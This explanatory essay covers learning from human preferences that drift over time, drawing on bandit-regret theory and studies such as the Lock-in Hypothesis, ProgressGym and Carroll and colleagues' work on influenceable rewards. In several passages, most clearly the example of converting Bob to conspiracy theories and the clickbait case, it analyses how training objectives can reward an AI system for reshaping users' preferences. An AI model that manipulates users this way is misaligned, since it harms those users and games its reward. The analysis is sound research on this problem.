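The first row could be a personal assistant that gets one rating a day from its only user. It needs to keep four months of ratings, and over that time the user's tastes may move by almost 13 percentage points. A service with a million ratings a day can discard those older than about 30 hours.

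The best memory is shorter when more ratings arrive each day, because older ratings help only by reducing noise. With 1,000 ratings a day, one day's average is still noisy, so including some outdated ratings can improve the estimate. With a million, the noise is small after a day or so, and going back further adds more error from bias than it removes from noise.

### Errors that respondents share

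This reasoning requires the errors of different respondents to cancel out. Wei and Srivastava, for example, assume that all rewards are independent samples. But a news story or a new page layout can push everyone's ratings in the same direction. Suppose that each day has its own disturbance, which shifts the gap between brief and stepwise answers by about s = 0.05 in either direction. More ratings from the same day do nothing to reduce this error. Only more days do, and balancing drift against both kinds of noise gives a window of about

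(K/n + s²)^(1/3) v^(−2/3) days

This is 16.5 days for 1,000 ratings a day and 13.6 days for a million, and it stays at 13.6 days at higher rates. Using the 1.26-day window instead would give a typical error of about 0.045 from the disturbances alone, compared with 0.014 for the 13.6-day window.

However, dynamic regret would not count these disturbances as errors. If everyone rates brief answers higher on Tuesday, the mean reward of brief answers rises that day, and the benchmark moves with it. The drift is then about 0.05 a day instead of 0.001, and the original formula shortens the window to about two hours for a million ratings a day. The theorems therefore favour a learner that follows every passing mood, but they do not establish whether the aim is to satisfy that mood or the more settled preference behind it.

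Disturbances that affect all arms equally are harmless. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, give an example with two arms. Each arm's mean reward combines a part shared by both arms, which changes quickly, and a part of its own, which changes more slowly. Both means fluctuate a lot, but the best arm changes only five times in 1,000 rounds. In their simulations, regret depended on how fast the arms' own parts changed and hardly depended on the shared part.

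An AI system can also create shared errors by influencing the people it learns from. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a language model and a group of users who are all trying to estimate the same fixed quantity. Each user makes private observations and also learns from the model, which in turn learns from the users. The users treat the model's view as independent evidence, although it already contains their own, so they count the same evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight that the model gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that users give to the model's. If

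(number of users) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the group becomes more and more confident in a false value. With 100 users, the threshold is reached when both weights are 0.1. In 15 simulations with the product at 1.1, the group settled on a false value every time, while at 0.9 it converged on the truth.

A shorter window doesn't prevent lock-in, because the newest opinions are already shaped by the old ones. The model is pessimistic in some ways, though. Qiu and colleagues note that people usually give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other outside evidence work against lock-in.

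### A loss that does not shrink

If values never stop drifting, regret grows in proportion to T, and the guarantee becomes a limit on the average loss per decision. This limit scales as (Kv/n)^(1/3). The table gives lower and upper limits on the loss for two styles and v = 0.001, in percentage points per answer. The lower limit comes from the worst-case problem of Besbes and colleagues, and the upper limit from Wei and Srivastava's bound for restarts with the tuned interval.

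| Ratings a day | Lower limit in the worst case | Rate without constants | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 1.26 | 66 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.126 | 6.6 |

For the smaller service, theory thus puts the lasting worst-case loss between one answer in 900 and two answers in three. The middle column, which is only a guide to scale, also shows that a larger service loses less per answer but more in total, about 1,260 helpful answers a day compared with 13 for the smaller one.

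Min and Russo relate this lasting loss to how unpredictably the best arm changes. They measure this unpredictability by the entropy rate, the average amount of new information per round needed to identify the best arm. If a fair coin picks the better of two arms in every round, the rate is one bit per round. If the arms swap places with probability 0.001 per round, it is about 0.011 bits, and if they swap on a fixed timetable, it is zero. The bound on the average loss combines this rate with the reward lost in acquiring each bit.

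This analysis assumes the learner knows the probabilities that govern the changes. Min and Russo suggest a company could estimate them from the thousands of experiments it has already run on its users. That is plausible for clicks on news stories, but less plausible for moral views, which may change once in a generation.

When the best arm changes too fast to follow, Min and Russo replace it with a less demanding benchmark that changes more slowly. For human values, this benchmark could be an answer style that is acceptable on most days, even if another style is slightly better on any given day.

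### When the learner changes what people want

All the guarantees for drift assume that the learner's choices do not affect how rewards change. Formally, Min and Russo assume that, given the state of the world up to now, its future is independent of what the learner has done and seen. This assumption is unlikely to hold for people who spend hours a day with a recommendation system or a chatbot.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) explain in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that ordinary regret can be misleading when a system's earlier choices affect later rewards. Suppose that a brief first answer makes every later user dislike every style, while any other first answer makes them like every style. A system that starts with a brief answer fails in every later round, yet its regret is zero because no other style would have done better in those rounds. Dynamic regret is also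 zero, since it too takes each round's rewards as given.

Arora and colleagues therefore propose policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had played another sequence of arms from the start. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret. The adversary can pick the arm the learner is most likely to play first and, if the learner plays it, impose the maximum loss in every round. This makes the expected policy regret at least T/K.

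Influence that wears off is easier to handle. If a choice affects rewards for at most m rounds, the learner can play each arm for a batch of more than m rounds and record only the average reward. Choices from earlier batches then affect only the start of each batch. Batching gives EXP3 policy regret of order T^(2/3) instead of √T, or about 2,150 instead of 316 for 100,000 questions, leaving out constants. This could deal with boredom that passes after a few answers, but not with a lasting change of values. The guarantee also compares the learner only with one fixed arm, so it doesn't cover values that drift by themselves.

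Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, show how easily a system can achieve low regret by changing its users. They describe a user's taste by a vector p of length 1 and each item by another such vector q. The user's rating of the item is p · q. After each recommendation, the taste becomes

p + η (p · q) q

rescaled to length 1, where η sets how impressionable the user is. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, in proportion to how strongly they feel.

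Suppose η = 0.1 and the system keeps recommending an item that the user initially rates at 0.2. After 25 recommendations, the rating has risen to 0.91, and it continues towards 1. Even compared with a rating of 1 in every round, the total regret is about 12 however long the system runs. Any item that the user likes slightly at first would also give constant regret, so the system needs to learn almost nothing about the user.

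The result is very different under Dean and Morgenstern's second measure of reward, the similarity between the user's current and initial tastes. In the example, this similarity falls to 0.2, and the loss over 10,000 recommendations is about 8,000. They prove that repeating any single item leads to linear regret on this measure, unless the item matches the initial taste exactly.

Dean and Morgenstern propose recommending a random mix of items whose pulls on the user's taste balance out, which can hold the taste near its starting point with only logarithmic regret. This requires a rich enough set of items, and users who become less impressionable over time. The system must also know the initial taste or infer it from reactions to recommendations, and each recommendation changes the taste a little. The rule for how taste changes is also an assumption, which they do not test on real users.

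A system can change people without aiming to, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that common training objectives can reward it for doing so. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially hates them, so the first one earns a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that earns 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead and adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them does best by converting him and keeping him converted.

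A bandit algorithm doesn't plan ahead, so it wouldn't accept the initial loss for the sake of later gains, but it might still show Bob a conspiracy theory while exploring. If it then kept showing him conspiracy theories, its dynamic regret would be 100 in the first round and zero in every later one. Over a long horizon, that is practically as good as leaving him alone, so dynamic regret cannot distinguish a system that follows Bob's preferences from one that changes them and then follows the new ones.

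Looking only one step ahead does not remove the problem either. It prevents influence that takes time to produce a reward, but it ignores the long-term harm that influence can do. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more attention today but makes users trust the service less later. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead will not.

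### Which preferences should be the standard

Dynamic regret measures each choice against what people prefer in that round. There is a good case for this, because the person who receives an answer now has to live with it, and a system that overrides people's current wishes needs some other authority for doing so. Current preferences are also the only ones the system can ask about.

But people sometimes ask to be held to an earlier preference. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Ordering the food defeats the purpose of her first request, but refusing denies her the right to change her mind.

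Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find problems with all of them:

| Preferences used to judge the system | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those at the time of each action | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Those at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to being influenced |
| Those at the start | Can lock people in, or leave them unhappy later |
| Those people would have had without the system | Rules out helping them develop beyond that |
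| Those at the time of each action, with no influence allowed | May leave the system unable to do anything |
| Those at the time of each action, without planning ahead | Can still favour clickbait |
| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The last standard allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. Bob's two sets of preferences disagree completely, so no active policy passes. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a single right answer, but note that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

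A system that tracks current values perfectly also reproduces their mistakes. In a society that accepted slavery, a system that always endorsed the majority view would have had zero dynamic regret. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this kind of argument against merely following values in *ProgressGym*. They worry that AI systems will reinforce today's moral blind spots, and they built a benchmark for methods that might avoid this.

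ProgressGym uses texts from the 13th to the 21st century. Qiu and colleagues trained two language models on the texts of each century, to stand in for the people of the time. A value profile with 19 dimensions, based on answers to moral questions, describes each model. An AI system then passes through the nine centuries and learns from each stand-in's preferences. There are three tasks:

- PG-Follow measures how closely the system matches the values of the current century.
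- PG-Predict also gives credit for matching later centuries, which count for more.
- PG-Coevolve lets the system influence the stand-ins and measures how far they move towards the values of later centuries.

The simplest method retrains the system on each century's preferences, and the others extrapolate. If 60 percent of people preferred an answer last century and 70 percent do now, a straight-line forecast gives 80 percent next century. This forecast is twice the new figure minus the old one, so it gives the old data a negative weight. Sliding windows and discounting never extrapolate this way, because they give old data a small positive weight or none.

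The table shows the better score of each method's two variants, where higher is better. Unlike DPO, RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) first trains a separate reward model.

| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Coevolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on current values | 4.28 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| First-order extrapolation | 6.24 | 6.95 | 27.16 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
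| Second-order extrapolation | 6.75 | 6.68 | 29.49 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

With DPO, retraining on current values did best even at prediction. With RLHF, second-order extrapolation did best at both following and predicting, but both extrapolation methods broke the model in the coevolution task, where retraining on current values scored 38.65. The choice of training method often mattered more than whether the system extrapolated. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They say that the stand-ins reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent, and that the texts come from a narrow range of cultures.

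Two of the tasks reward similarity to later centuries, which assumes that later values are better. Higher scores wouldn't resolve this philosophical problem. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral because it doesn't decide in advance which direction is progress, but it still assumes that history has gone in the right direction. A system that extrapolated a society's growing intolerance would also score well.

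Current language models already seem to reflect present-day opinion more than past opinion. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compares GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with successive waves of an international opinion survey and finds that both match the latest wave best. It attributes this to feedback from present-day annotators, although recent training text could have the same effect.

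### Changed minds and noisy answers

Someone who answers the same question differently today may have changed their mind, or may just be tired. To study this, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six questions came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled.

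On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question, and more often when the choice was hard. Their values need not have changed. Someone who picks patient A with probability 0.8 every time will depart from that choice 20 percent of the time. V is then zero, and an algorithm does best by using the whole record.

But there were also signs of real change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. The signs were clearest among the 153 people, out of 404, whose answers and fitted models were both less stable than the median. For them, a model trained on one session made more errors the later the questions were asked, and the increase was significant for three of the four training sessions. Constant noise would not explain this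 increase, because it would make a model equally inaccurate throughout, but growing fatigue could.

The more stable participants also came to rely on fewer features of the patients. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the system should follow their later answers. Or they may have been saving effort, in which case their earlier, more careful answers are better evidence. Discounting, including non-stationary DPO, always favours the later answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation applies to an individual, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

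### When different people answer

Average preferences can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 70 percent of students and 40 percent of professionals find brief answers helpful. If students fall from 80 to 20 percent of respondents, the average falls from 64 to 46 percent. This adds 0.18 to the variation the budget must cover, just as if users had changed their views.

If the respondents are also the system's users, it should follow this shift, because its users now want something different. If the respondents are hired annotators, the shift may reflect only whom the company recruited that month. The learner would then move away from what its users want, and forgetting faster would make it do so sooner.

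One remedy is to treat the group as a context and estimate each group's preferences separately. Min and Russo recommend contexts for predictable differences, such as those between day and night. In the example, both groups' estimates would stay the same, and the system could weight each estimate by that group's share of users. But each group supplies only part of the ratings, so its estimate needs a longer memory. The method also works only for differences the developer has thought to record.

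Another remedy is to compare people only with themselves, as Keswani and colleagues did. In their study, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but 404 completed at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five. People who complete all five may differ from those who drop out, so even this kind of panel can give a wrong estimate of how fast the wider population is changing.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* comes closest to a large-scale test. Qiu and colleagues examined 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. They measured how diverse the ideas in users' messages were and checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the site switched to a new version of the model. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, their main measure turned downwards at all three switches they could test.

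New versions may also attract different users, so the study repeated the analysis on the most active 1 percent of users, controlling for who each user was. All six measures still pointed towards less diversity, but only two of the effects were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.07). A changing mix of users may explain part of the original result, or the smaller sample may have made a real effect harder to detect. The study also measures what people write about rather than which answers they prefer.
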